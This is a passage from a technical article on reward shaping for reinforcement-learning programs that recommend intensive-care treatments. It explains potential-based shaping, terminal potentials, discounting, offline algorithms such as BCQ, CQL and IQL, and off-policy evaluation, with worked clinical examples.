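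Klassen illustrates the alternative with a bicycle that loses one point per move and earns 100 at the goal. If the designer adds three points for every move towards the goal, a move forward earns two points and a move back loses one, so riding back and forth gains a point each time. If the three points instead come from a potential that rises by three at each position, a move back loses an extra three points, and the round trip loses two points, as it did originally. Randløv and Alstrøm met this problem in 1998, when they rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards its goal without penalising it for driving away, and it circled near the starting point. The lactate loop is a clinical example of the same fault.

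### What the converse rules out

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If a shaping reward does not have the potential-based form, adding it changes the best policy in at least one environment, but not necessarily in every environment or in any particular hospital.

As Grześ (2017) explains in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, the proof constructs environments whose transition probabilities make the added reward harmful. With other probabilities, the same reward may be harmless. For example, it cannot favour one treatment over another if its average is the same after every treatment in every state and all episodes are equally long. Riachi and colleagues therefore state that potential-based shaping is the only kind that can guarantee an unchanged optimum "without further knowledge of the transition dynamics". *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result to cases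 where the designer has certain kinds of knowledge about the transitions.

A bonus for blood pressure in the recommended range is therefore not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, but no theorem shows that it misleads a sepsis program. The bonus is harmless if it doesn't conflict with survival, but a designer can't rely on that without knowing how treatments affect survival, which the program was meant to learn.

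### Shaping as a set of starting values

Potential-based rewards leave the optimum alone, so any benefit must come from the way the program learns. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed precisely what they do. Q-learning starts with a guess for every action value and corrects it after each step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

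The learning rate $\alpha$ scales each correction. Two programs that learn from the same experiences make the same corrections if one starts from a guess $Q_0(s,a)$ and receives the shaping reward in addition to $r$, while the other starts from $Q_0(s,a) + \Phi(s)$ and receives only $r$. In the first program, the shaping reward adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the bracket. In the second, the starting values add the same two terms, because the estimate for the next state contains $\Phi(s')$ and the estimate being corrected contains $\Phi(s)$. The first corrections are therefore equal, and by induction so are all later ones.

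The two tables of values always differ by $\Phi(s)$, which is the same for every treatment in a given state. A program that chooses by comparing the values of treatments therefore behaves the same with either table, even if it sometimes picks a treatment at random to explore. A potential is thus an initial guess about how good each state is, which the program corrects as evidence comes in.

With a few hundred states in a table, as in the AI Clinician, a designer could enter the guesses directly as starting values instead of using shaping rewards. Starting values are harder to set in a neural network, which also calculates values for states it was not trained on. In *From Reward Shaping to Q-Shaping*, Wu (2024) tries to set them by training the network on values from a language model. Across 20 simulated tasks, Wu reports an average improvement of about 17% over the best competing method for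 each task.

Guidelines often recommend a treatment rather than a state, and a potential that depends only on the state cannot express this. *Calculus on MDPs* lists two extensions from the literature, to potentials that depend on the state and the action and to potentials that depend on time. With the first extension, the action values become $Q(s,a) - \Phi(s,a)$, so the amount subtracted can differ between treatments. Suppose the designer gives norepinephrine a potential of 5 for the 78-year-old, because the guideline recommends it, and gives fluid a potential of zero. The learned values are 36 for norepinephrine and 38 for fluid, so the program would choose fluid over the drug that the designer meant to encourage. The program has to add the potentials back before choosing, which restores the values to 41 and 38.

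A potential that depends on time suits recommendations with a deadline, such as the fluid volume to give in the first three hours. The sum still cancels as long as the program uses the same potential value when it arrives at a state as when it leaves. But shaping is no longer equivalent to using fixed starting values, as Müller and Kudenko (2025) note in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* for potentials that change during learning.

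### The potential at the end of the episode

One term left after the cancellation, $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$, depends on treatment. Grześ illustrates its effect with an example of two exits. The first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the second gives no reward but has a potential of 1,000. Coming from a state with zero potential, the program receives $100 + 10\gamma$ at the first exit and $1000\gamma$ at the second. It therefore chooses the exit with no reward whenever $\gamma$ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, and clinical programs use discount factors close to 1.

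The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the final *shaping reward* to zero. The 2017 paper explains that this fails because the sum of shaping rewards then ends one state sooner, leaving over the potential of the state before the exit. With a final *potential* of zero, the last shaping reward is $-\Phi(s_{N-1})$, which cancels the potential the program has accumulated.

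The potential needs to be zero wherever an episode ends, whether at discharge, at death or at the end of a data window. If the records stop after 72 hours and the program counts no later rewards, the state at 72 hours needs a potential of zero, whatever the patient's condition. The same state keeps its ordinary potential when it occurs in the middle of another patient's stay. Any constant shared by all endings would work without discounting, but with discounting a nonzero constant $C$ leaves a term $\gamma^N C$ that depends on the length of the stay, so zero is the safe choice.

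The need for a zero potential at the end also explains why a constant bonus favours long stays. Müller and Kudenko observe that adding $c$ to every reward is the same as using a constant potential of $c/(\gamma-1)$, except at the end. For a bonus of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, that potential is −100. Going from −100 to zero at the end would add 100 points in place of the last bonus, so the added rewards would have the same discounted total for short and long stays. A designer who adds only the bonus leaves out these 100 points.

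### The discount factor has to match

The shaping formula has to contain the same discount factor as the program's training. Many designers use the plain difference $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, which is correct only if $\gamma = 1$. Otherwise it splits into two parts:

$$\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) = \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)\right] + (1-\gamma)\,\Phi(s')$$

The bracketed term is potential-based. The remainder is an ordinary reward or penalty for the patient's current state, which the program receives at every step. Each of these amounts is small when $\gamma$ is close to 1, but they add up to the full potential if the potential stays the same for a very long time.

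### A reward for patients with brain injuries

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Vital Signs in Patients With Traumatic Brain Injury*, used a reward that comes close to the required form. They trained and tested a program on the records of 2,745 intensive-care patients. Every two hours for the first 72 hours, it selects a range for the patient's MAP and another for body temperature. Until the last step, the reward is

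$$r_t = -0.3\,(\text{SOFA}_{t+1} - \text{SOFA}_t)$$

The last step brings 50 points if the patient is alive after 28 days and −50 if not. The discount factor is 0.99.

Without discounting, the SOFA rewards add up to 0.3 times the difference between the first score and the last. The score runs from 0 to 24, so the sum cannot exceed 7.2, no matter how long the stay or how often the score changes. Discounting doesn't raise this limit. The total from a bonus of 0.3 for each step in a target range would have no such limit.

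The ceiling also limits how much survival the program can give up for SOFA rewards. Two treatments of the same patient start from the same score, so their SOFA rewards can differ by at most 7.2 points. Survival and death are 100 points apart, so the limit is 7.2 percentage points of survival. The loss would realistically be much smaller, because the rewards differ by the full 7.2 points only if one treatment ends with a score of 0 and the other with 24.

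The reward still departs from the theorem in two places. The first is the missing discount, which adds a penalty at each step compared with the correctly discounted version. Because the potential is −0.3 times SOFA, the penalty is 0.003 times SOFA. For a patient whose score stays at 10, that is 0.03 points per step, or 0.9 over 35 steps after discounting. The reward therefore slightly favors early recovery. After discounting, a five-point fall in SOFA earns 1.5 points in the first step but only 1.07 in the thirty-fifth. Most doctors would probably favor early recovery too, but the survival reward doesn't include that preference.

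The other departure matters more. The reward at the last step depends on survival and contains no SOFA term, so nothing cancels the potential of the last recorded score. Grześ found that setting the final shaping reward to zero, instead of the final potential, is insufficient. Suppose one policy saves 81% of patients and leaves them with an average last score of 7, while another saves 80% and leaves them with an average of 3. The second policy receives one point less reward for survival but 1.2 points more for the lower score, so the program would select it, ignoring discounting.

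To remove the effect, the designers would have to add 0.3 times the last SOFA score to the final reward. This would add 2.1 points for a patient who ends with a score of 7 and 0.9 for one who ends with a score of 3. The sicker patient gets more because the earlier rewards have already deducted those points. It is hard to say how often the leftover term changes a recommendation. Patients who die tend to have high scores at the end, so much of the time the term only makes the penalty for death slightly larger.

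Zhang and colleagues also left SOFA out of the state, but the theorem requires a potential that depends only on the state. The sum still cancels along a single patient's record, because the patient has a first and last score whether or not the state includes them. But the program learns averages over patients with the same state. For example, two groups of patients might have the same state just before the end of the episode but hidden SOFA scores of 11 and 8, with doctors having aimed for a higher blood pressure in the sicker group. If the designers had set the final potential to zero, the last step would return 3.3 points in the first group and 2.4 in the second. The higher pressure would then appear to be 0.9 points better even though it had helped no one.

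The distortion in this study is probably smaller than that, because the researchers collected most of the measurements from which doctors calculate SOFA. These included the Glasgow Coma Scale (a rating of consciousness), platelets, bilirubin, creatinine and blood oxygen, so the program could approximate the score. But SOFA also adds a point when blood pressure (MAP) is below 70 mm Hg, and MAP is one of the two things the program controls. Raising MAP past 70 can therefore earn the program 0.3 points of reward by definition, even if it doesn't help the patient.

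### Why the size still matters for learning

The theorem covers the policy that the program would find with unlimited learning. The potential affects how fast the program finds that policy, and Wiewiora warned in 2003 that a bad choice of potential can make learning very slow, just as bad starting values can.

The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy. Every best action then has an average total reward of zero, and every other action has a negative one, so the program can recognise a mistake after one step instead of waiting for the outcome. Nobody knows these values in advance, but Riachi and colleagues suggest using an estimate of the patient's risk of death. With outcome rewards of ±100 and no discounting, the potential is 100 minus 200 times the risk. Estimates from hospital records have their own errors, because doctors treated the sicker patients differently.

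Even the ideal potential can fail to help. Müller and Kudenko tested it on a simulated 25-by-25 grid in which the program has to find its way from one corner to the opposite one. When all action values started at 1 or at −1, the program had not learned the route after 100,000 steps. Starting from zero, it learned quickly. The reason lies in the first correction. If all values start at $Q_{\text{init}}$, an action's value rises after its first trial only if

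$$r + F > (1-\gamma)\,Q_{\text{init}}$$

If the starting values are too high, even the best action does worse than its estimate on the first trial, so the program tries the others. The program can end up repeating a mediocre action if the values are too low, because that action does better than its estimate.

Müller and Kudenko show that there is a limit to how far making the potential larger can help when episodes end, because the last step takes the potential back. If a clinical program's values start at zero, the reward for survival is 100 and the potential just before discharge is 120, the final step gives 100 − 120 = −20 points, so discharging a healthy patient at first counts as a failure. The program would eventually correct this, but until then the shaping steers it away from the goal. In the tasks they analyse, where reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and every other step gives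 0, the highest and lowest potentials can differ by at most 1 if the early signals are all to point in the right direction.

Their alternative shifts the potential by adding the same constant to every state except the final ones. This keeps the states in the same order and changes each ordinary shaping reward by a fixed amount $b$. Choosing $b = (1-\gamma)Q_{\text{init}} - r$, where $r$ is the usual reward per step, compensates for the mismatch. Of the shifts they tried on a grid where only the goal gave a reward, this was the only one with which the program learned the best route within 250,000 steps.

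Results were mixed on a grid where each step subtracted one point. With a discount factor of 0.95 and starting values of zero, the correct shift lowers every potential by 20. Because the final potential has to stay at zero, any ending adds about 20 points, even if the experimenters merely cut the episode off after 250 steps. Some runs learned very quickly, while others kept returning to places where an earlier episode had been cut off. A clinical program with a fixed 72-hour window has many such cutoffs.

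Müller and Kudenko also trained neural networks on two standard control problems. In the first, the program must drive an underpowered car out of a valley and loses a point per step. The predicted shift of 1 gave the best results, and with most other shifts the program could not solve the task reliably. In the second, the program balances a pole on a cart. Any shift of zero or below beat learning without shaping, and positive shifts made performance much worse. Both are small simulated problems in which early estimates determine what the program tries next. A program that learns only from existing records does not try actions as it learns, so it is doubtful how far the gains carry over.

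Continuous potentials have a further drawback that affects risk estimates in particular. Suppose the potential is the patient's estimated chance of survival in per cent, and it rises from 80 to 80.5 in one step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the shaping reward is

$$0.99 \times 80.5 - 80 \approx -0.3$$

The program loses points even though the patient has improved. At this level, any improvement of less than about 0.8 produces a reward with the wrong sign. These errors cancel over the episode, but they can mislead the program early on. A coarse score such as SOFA is less prone to them. With a properly discounted potential of −0.3 times SOFA, a one-point change always produces a reward with the right sign.

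### What invariance does not protect

When all the conditions hold, the best policy under the shaped reward is also the best policy for the outcome reward as the designer wrote it. In the brain-injury program, a patient who survives with severe disability earns the same 50 points as one who recovers fully, and so does a patient who dies on day 29. These outcomes would still count equally under a correctly built potential, even one based on neurological recovery, because the recovery points would cancel by the end of the episode. Potential-based shaping also preserves the side effects of discounting, such as the lighter penalty for a late death.

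A designer may also want the program to follow a guideline because it reduces suffering or complications that the survival reward ignores. Potential-based shaping can make the program try the recommended treatment sooner, but it cannot make the final policy favour that treatment for those reasons. The leftover SOFA term in Zhang and colleagues' reward is not necessarily a mistake, since it is reasonable to prefer survivors with less organ failure. But the term is then a second goal, with each SOFA point worth 0.3 percentage points of survival, and the designers have to justify that exchange rate on medical grounds.

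## What changes when the data are fixed

When a program can experiment, shaping helps mainly by changing what it tries next. *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) notes that policies learned with potential-based shaping reach the same optimum as unshaped ones but differ during learning. Shaping's best-known advantage, better exploration, disappears when a program learns from hospital records, because the records contain the same patients and doses whatever rewards the designer attaches to them.

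Rewards at every step may still have other advantages. They carry information back to early decisions in fewer passes through the data. Offline, however, another pass takes only computing time, and a program that keeps its values in a table will eventually learn the values of early decisions without them. Faster credit assignment matters more for a neural network that stops training after a set number of updates.

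Potential-based shaping does not make complete returns less noisy, because it subtracts the same $\Phi(s)$ from the return of every patient who starts in state $s$. If one of them survives (+100 points) and another dies (−100), their returns still differ by 200. Shaping can reduce noise only when the program uses rewards from just the next few steps and has poor estimates of what comes later.

A guideline bonus is different because it rewards something much easier to measure than survival. In the earlier example, treatments A and B save 80% and 76% of patients, so with rewards of ±15, A leads by 1.2 points. If the records contain 100 comparable patients on each treatment, the standard error of that difference is about 1.8 points, and B looks better by chance about 25% of the time. Suppose each step in the target range now earns a bonus of 0.1. If B meets the target in six more steps than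 A, the bonus halves A's true lead, and the chance of choosing B rises to about 37%, ignoring noise in the bonus itself. If A meets it in six more steps than B, the chance falls to about 15%. A guideline reward can therefore make up for scarce data when the guideline favours the better treatment. When it favours the worse one, a weight that would be safe with unlimited data can still make the wrong choice more likely with a few hundred patients.

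### Three algorithms for fixed records

Offline, ordinary Q-learning can seriously overestimate the value of treatments because each update uses the highest estimate among all treatments in the next state, including treatments that no doctor gave there. Suppose all 25 treatments are equally good and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of five points. The highest estimate will then be about ten points too high on average. A program that can experiment would try that treatment and correct the estimate, but offline the error remains and spreads to earlier states. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup called this problem extrapolation error in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) and proposed batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) to prevent it.

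BCQ limits the choice of treatments. In the version for a fixed menu of actions, which *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) introduced, the program first estimates the behaviour policy $\mu(a|s)$, the share of patients in state $s$ who received treatment $a$. It then divides each share by that of the most common treatment and keeps only the treatments above a threshold $\delta$:

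$$A(s) = \left\{a : \frac{\mu(a|s)}{\max_b \mu(b|s)} > \delta\right\}$$

BCQ then proceeds as in Q-learning, but takes the maximum only over $A(s')$, and the final policy also chooses only from the permitted treatments. Suppose doctors gave patients like the 78-year-old low-dose norepinephrine in 40% of cases, extra fluid in 20% and high-dose norepinephrine in 6%. The ratios are 1, 0.5 and 0.15, so a threshold of 0.3 rules out the high dose, while 0.1 permits it. With a threshold of zero, BCQ becomes ordinary Q-learning, except that it excludes treatments with no records. With a threshold near 1, it imitates the doctors' most common choice. *Data-Efficient Pipeline for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data* (2022) describes tests of thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5 in sepsis simulators, and notes that a higher threshold leaves BCQ less data to learn from.

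Conservative Q-learning (CQL) permits every treatment but lowers the values of those that the records support poorly. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual squared error. In the most common version, the program minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_s\!\left[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \sum_a \mu(a|s)\,Q(s,a)\right] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\right]$$

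where $y$ is the ordinary Q-learning target, the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and $\alpha$ is now the weight of the penalty. The logarithm is a smooth version of the highest value in the state, and the term after it is the average value of what doctors did. With a table of values, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q(s,a) = \bar y - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)} - 1\right)$$

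Here $\bar y$ is the average target, and $\pi(a|s)$ is the share that treatment $a$ would get if the program chose treatments in proportion to $e^{Q}$. If the program would give a treatment to 50% of patients and doctors gave it to 5%, the treatment's value drops by $9\alpha$. The value rises a little if the program would use the treatment less often than the doctors did.

Zhang and Tan (2023) show in *Adaptive Reward Shifting Based on Behavior Proximity for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that each CQL update amounts to adding $\alpha$ to the target for recorded actions and subtracting $\alpha$ from the current estimate for the others. They also prove that if the best action is missing from the records, too large an $\alpha$ can make the program less likely to choose it. Kim and Oh (2026) address this excessive caution in *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement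 Learning* with updates that use several recorded steps at once.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) avoids the problem by never estimating the value of an unrecorded treatment during training. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, divide the work into three steps. The program first learns a value $V(s)$ for each state by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\left|\tau - \mathbb{1}[u<0]\right|\,u^2\right], \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

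over the recorded treatments. With $\tau = 0.5$, $V$ is the average value of what doctors did. A higher $\tau$ counts the better treatments more heavily, and as $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the value of the best recorded treatment. The program then fits $Q(s,a)$ to $r + \gamma V(s')$. Finally, it imitates the doctors, weighting each recorded decision by $e^{\beta(Q-V)}$, so that better decisions count more.

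Suppose half the doctors gave the 78-year-old's group norepinephrine, worth 41, and half gave fluid, worth 38. With $\tau = 0.9$, $V$ is 40.7. The *advantage* $Q - V$ is 0.3 for norepinephrine and −2.7 for fluid, so with $\beta = 1$ the final policy is about 20 times as likely to choose norepinephrine as fluid. Learning $Q$ separately averages over what happened to different patients after the same treatment. Without that step, a patient who recovered by luck would make the treatment look good. Averaging can't correct for luck if the records contain only one such patient.

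### Why potential-based shaping cancels in all three

With correct discounting and a final potential of zero, potential-based shaping lowers every action value in a state by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$. All three algorithms preserve this shift when they compute their values exactly.

BCQ permits treatments based only on how often doctors gave them. Shaping lowers the highest value among the permitted treatments in the next state by $\Phi(s')$, which, after discounting, cancels the $\gamma\Phi(s')$ in the shaping reward. Every treatment's value in state $s$ therefore falls by $\Phi(s)$, and the treatments keep the same ranking.

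In CQL, both terms of the penalty fall by $\Phi(s)$:

$$\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)} - \sum_a \mu(a|s)\left[Q(s,a)-\Phi(s)\right] = \log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \sum_a \mu(a|s)\,Q(s,a)$$

The squared error doesn't change either, because the estimate and its target shift by the same amount. In IQL, shaping subtracts $\Phi(s)$ from both $V(s)$ and $Q(s,a)$, so their difference doesn't change. With the earlier potential of −10, $V$ rises from 40.7 to 50.7, and the advantages are still 0.3 and −2.7.

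So with exact values, a correctly built potential does not change the policy that the program learns offline. The program still learns any mistakes that the records lead it to make. Any measured difference must come from a departure from these ideal conditions.

### Where the cancellation fails

The simplest failure occurs when a program assigns a fixed low value to treatments missing from the records. Suppose survival earns 100 points and death zero, so zero is the lowest possible value. Suppose also that the potential, $\Phi(s)$, is the patient's estimated chance of survival in per cent. Shaping subtracts the potential from the learned values, so for a patient with a potential of 50, recorded treatments worth 41 and 38 become worth −9 and −12. An unrecorded treatment fixed at zero then ranks above both. The designer has to lower the fixed value by $\Phi(s)$ as well, or exclude the treatment,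 as BCQ does.

Neural networks produce a milder version of the same fault. Their estimates usually start near zero, and training corrects them mainly for recorded treatments. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, show that adding a constant to every reward is equivalent to changing a network's starting values. A positive constant raises the correct values above the untrained estimates, so unrecorded treatments look worse. They report that adding a positive constant improved existing offline algorithms. When a program can experiment, a negative constant is more useful because it makes untried actions look attractive.

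The same reasoning suggests that two sensible potentials could have opposite effects, even though both favour healthier states and would lead to the same policy if the values were exact. A potential equal to minus the SOFA score is negative, so it raises the values of recorded treatments, most of all for the sickest patients, and should keep the program closer to what doctors did. An estimated chance of survival is positive and should do the reverse. The size of the effect in a real program depends on how the network generalises from recorded treatments to unrecorded ones. IQL is less exposed because it learns values without evaluating unrecorded treatments. Kostrikov and colleagues even subtracted 1 from every reward in one group of maze tasks.

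In a table that uses every recorded transition, the $\Phi(s')$ in the reward cancels the $\Phi(s')$ in the next state's value, even if the sample is small and the treatment appears only twice. But if a patient reaches a state from which no record continues, the program has no estimate for that state. If it substitutes zero, the $\Phi(s')$ in the reward is not cancelled.

Records that stop before the true end routinely cause this problem. A final potential of zero is right only if the program treats the stay as finished when the 72-hour window closes. If the program instead estimates what comes next from other patients, the last state should keep its ordinary potential, and setting that potential to zero adds $-\gamma\Phi(s_N)$ to the final reward. With a potential of −0.3 times SOFA, the program then gains almost 3 points when a patient reaches the end of the window with a score of 10, but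 only about 0.9 when the score is 3.

### Larger rewards weaken the algorithm's caution

Multiplying every reward by $k$ leaves the best policy unchanged in theory, but it changes how CQL balances reward against caution. Write the new values as $Q = k\tilde Q$ and the new targets as $y = k\tilde y$, then divide the whole CQL objective by $k^2$:

$$\frac{\alpha}{k}\,\mathbb{E}_s\!\left[\frac1k\log\sum_a e^{k\tilde Q(s,a)} - \sum_a\mu(a|s)\,\tilde Q(s,a)\right] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[(\tilde Q(s,a)-\tilde y)^2\right]$$

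The penalty now has a weight of $\alpha/k$, so making the rewards ten times as large makes the penalty count about a tenth as much. The first term in the bracket also moves closer to the true maximum, but this effect is smaller.

In the earlier example, CQL with $\alpha = 1$ lowered the estimated value of a rarely given treatment by nine points. Nine points equal 30 percentage points of survival when the outcome rewards are ±15, but only 4.5 when they are ±100. Changing the rewards from ±15 to ±100 without adjusting $\alpha$ therefore makes the program much less cautious.

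Large bonuses can have the same effect on the choices they influence. If the rare treatment keeps blood pressure in range for six more steps, a bonus of 0.2 per step adds 1.2 points, less than the nine-point deduction. A bonus of 2 per step adds 12 points, which outweighs the deduction. The program then chooses treatments with little evidence in the records in order to meet the guideline target. Potential-based shaping doesn't carry this risk when values are exact, because it adds no difference in value between treatments.

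In IQL, multiplying rewards by $k$ has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by $k$. Doubling the rewards turns the 20-to-1 preference for norepinephrine into about 400 to 1. BCQ's list of permitted treatments does not depend on rewards. Kostrikov and colleagues divided the rewards in their simulated running tasks by the gap between the best and worst recorded returns. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) reports that IQL's total score fell by 17.2% without such normalisation. Normalising controls the overall scale of the rewards but does not change the ratio between guideline rewards and the outcome reward.

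### Good policies from wrong rewards

An offline algorithm's caution can also hide a bad reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 policies on simulated robot tasks, using five offline algorithms, including CQL and IQL. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers or the true rewards multiplied by −1, and many of the policies still worked well. On some datasets from a simulated one-legged robot that must hop forward without falling, these policies did better than the policy that produced the data, and occasionally better than policies trained on the true reward.

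One reason is that cautious algorithms avoid actions that lead out of the situations covered by the records, a tendency the researchers call a survival instinct (unrelated to patients' survival). The other is that the records favoured good behaviour. A recording of the hopping robot ended when the robot fell, so the long recordings came from good runs, and a program that stayed within the data learned to stay upright. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently cautious algorithm can learn a nearly optimal policy from a wrong reward if every policy that stays within the data and is close to the best under that reward also does well under the true one.

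The effect had limits. In a running task where every recording had the same length, wrong rewards mostly produced policies no better than imitation. Training on records from a more varied mix of policies also required a better reward, because the learned policy could stay within the data in more ways. CQL with wrong rewards failed almost completely on the records of a two-legged walking robot.

Hospital records probably have some of this helpful bias, because doctors avoid obviously dangerous doses. The length of a record is a much less reliable guide, since a short stay can mean a quick recovery or an early death. A policy that looks reasonable after training with guideline rewards doesn't show that the rewards were sound, because the algorithm may have stayed close to what the doctors did. The same rewards could do harm with a less cautious algorithm or with records from hospitals whose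 practices vary more.

Li and colleagues suggest training on deliberately wrong rewards as a check. If a sepsis program performs equally well with its guideline rewards replaced by random numbers, its performance is not due to the guideline. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, similarly recommends separating the effect of a changed reward from the effect of the algorithm's caution.

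### Potentials learned from biased records

A designer can also use old records to construct the potential, for example by estimating each state's value. This goes wrong when doctors acted on information missing from the records. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, illustrate the problem with a walking robot. The demonstrator can sense the right step size, but the learner cannot. The true value is 5.0 when the robot is unsteady and 5.5 when it is steady. Standard estimates from a skilled demonstrator's records are 10 for both states. Estimates from an unskilled demonstrator's records are −23 for the unsteady state and −42 for the steady one, so a potential based on them would penalise the robot for regaining its balance.

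They propose a potential that cannot be lower than the true optimal value. For each action, they weight the recorded results by how often the demonstrator chose it and assume the best possible result for the remaining cases. In a one-step example with treatments that doctors chose 40% of the time, recorded survival of 50% and 90% would give upper limits of 80% and 96%. If doctors chose them only 10% of the time, the limits would be 95% and 99%. With 25 possible treatments, such a potential could be almost the same for every patient.

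Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, extended the method to simulated robots with continuous movements. They removed one or more sensor readings in 18 test settings, built potentials from the records and trained each robot by trial and error. Compared with training without shaping, potentials from CQL lowered the average score by 15%, while the new potentials raised it by 29%, although the median gain was only 9% and results varied widely between runs. The CQL result shows that a misleading potential can worsen performance over a realistic amount of training, even though it leaves the best policy unchanged.

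Both methods rely on further online training, which can reveal that a potential was misleading. A sepsis program would instead learn its action values from the same biased records that supplied the potential. A better potential could not correct those values, because it would shift the value of every treatment in a given state by the same amount.

### How little direct evidence there is

Experiments that compare potential-based shaping with hand-written bonuses on the same fixed data are hard to find in any field, and the closest ones address other questions. For example, *ROLeR* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "reward shaping" for a recommender-system method that corrects predicted user ratings by looking at similar users. The method adds neither a potential nor a bonus for intermediate goals.

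*Improving Offline RL by Blending Heuristics* (2023) proposes a method that relabels rewards and discount factors using the returns that followed in the records, and relies on those returns more where they are high. In intensive care, a high return may only mean that the patient was less ill to begin with.

*RynnValue* (2026) studies robot tasks and has the cleanest design of the three. It labels one set of successful and failed attempts with several different rewards, then trains on each version with IQL. One version has only the reward for completing the task, and the others add potentials from different models, such as the negative of the predicted time to completion. The transitions, starting policy and training settings are identical, so the comparison isolates the effects of the potential and its weight. No version includes a hand-written bonus.

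A sepsis version could encode one guideline first as a potential and then as a bonus, train the same algorithm on the same records with each, and compare survival under the resulting policies. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* likewise recommends judging offline shaping by the original goal, and restricting it to the potential-based form or checking it against known outcomes where possible. The survey adds that further online training might expose errors that fixed data cannot reveal, but nobody can let a sepsis program experiment on patients.

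## How shaped policies are scored, and how the score can mislead

Off-policy evaluation scores a new policy using recorded hospital stays in which doctors followed their own. The two common methods are weighted importance sampling, which reweights the recorded stays, and fitted Q-evaluation, which estimates action values for the new policy. Both use a reward function that the evaluator supplies, and neither can show whether that reward measures the right thing.

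### Reweighting the recorded stays

Weighted importance sampling (WIS) counts a stay more heavily if the doctors happened to treat the patient as the new policy would have. For every decision in stay $i$, the evaluator divides the probability that the new policy $\pi$ would make it by the probability $\mu$ that the doctors would, and then multiplies the ratios together. The resulting weight $\rho_i$ goes into a weighted average of the returns $G_i$:

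$$\rho_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\mu(a_t|s_t)} \qquad\qquad \hat V = \frac{\sum_i \rho_i\, G_i}{\sum_i \rho_i}$$

Suppose each stay has two decisions. The doctors give a high dose 20% of the time and a low dose 80% of the time, and the new policy does the reverse. A high dose has a ratio of 4 and a low dose a ratio of 0.25. Of 25 patients, one would typically have received two high doses (weight 16), eight one of each (weight 1 each) and 16 two low doses (weight 1/16 each). The weights add up to 25, and the patient who received two high doses accounts for 64% of the total.

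If the patient with two high doses survived, along with six of the eight and 12 of the 16, the estimated survival under the new policy is (16 + 6 + 0.75)/25, or 91%. If that patient died, the estimate is 27%.

The *effective sample size* measures this dependence on a few records:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \rho_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \rho_i^2}$$

In the example, the effective sample size is 625/264, so the 25 stays carry about as much information as 2.4 equally weighted ones. Longer stays can reduce it further because each stay's weight is the product of its ratios at every step. A ratio of 2 at each of 18 steps gives a weight of about 262,000.

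When a policy is evaluated on real records, a few patients can carry most of the weight. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) evaluated a treatment policy on 44,894 stroke patients and found an effective sample size of 94, or 0.21%, against a commonly recommended minimum of 10%. The largest weight was nearly 10<sup>15</sup>, although each patient had only two decisions.

Weights that large usually come from a very small $\mu$ in the denominator, and $\mu$ is an estimate. Luo and colleagues found in sepsis records that the estimated probabilities were often least accurate where they were smallest, which is where errors distort the weights most. Recalibrating the probabilities made the largest weights even larger. Evaluators can cap the weights, but this moves the estimate back towards the value of the doctors' own policy.

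### Estimating the value of a fixed policy

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) avoids these products. The evaluator fixes the policy and proceeds as follows:

1. Start with a rough guess, such as zero, for every action value.
2. For each recorded step, calculate a target: the reward, plus the discounted value of the next state if the new policy chose the treatment there. At the last step the target is the reward alone.
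3. Fit a new set of action values to these targets by regression.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the values settle.
5. Average the values of the policy's first choices over the patients' states at admission.

The target in the second step is

$$y = r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a'|s')\,Q(s',a')$$

Q-learning would take the highest value in the next state instead of this average. Suppose 60% of patients in a late state survive after a high dose and 80% after a low one, and the reward is 100 for survival and zero for death. Under a policy that chooses the high dose 80% of the time, the state has a value of 64. Without discounting, the evaluator uses 64 as the target for any earlier treatment that led to this state, while Q-learning would use 80.

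Policies need a separate evaluation because the training algorithm's own values tend to overestimate how well its chosen policy performs. Across about 450 training runs, Rhee found that improvements estimated directly from those values were 5 to 131 times as large as those estimated by fitted Q evaluation (FQE). Rhee also cites a 2021 comparison by Tang and Wiens in which FQE ranked policies with a rank correlation of 0.89, compared with less than 0.3 for the direct values.

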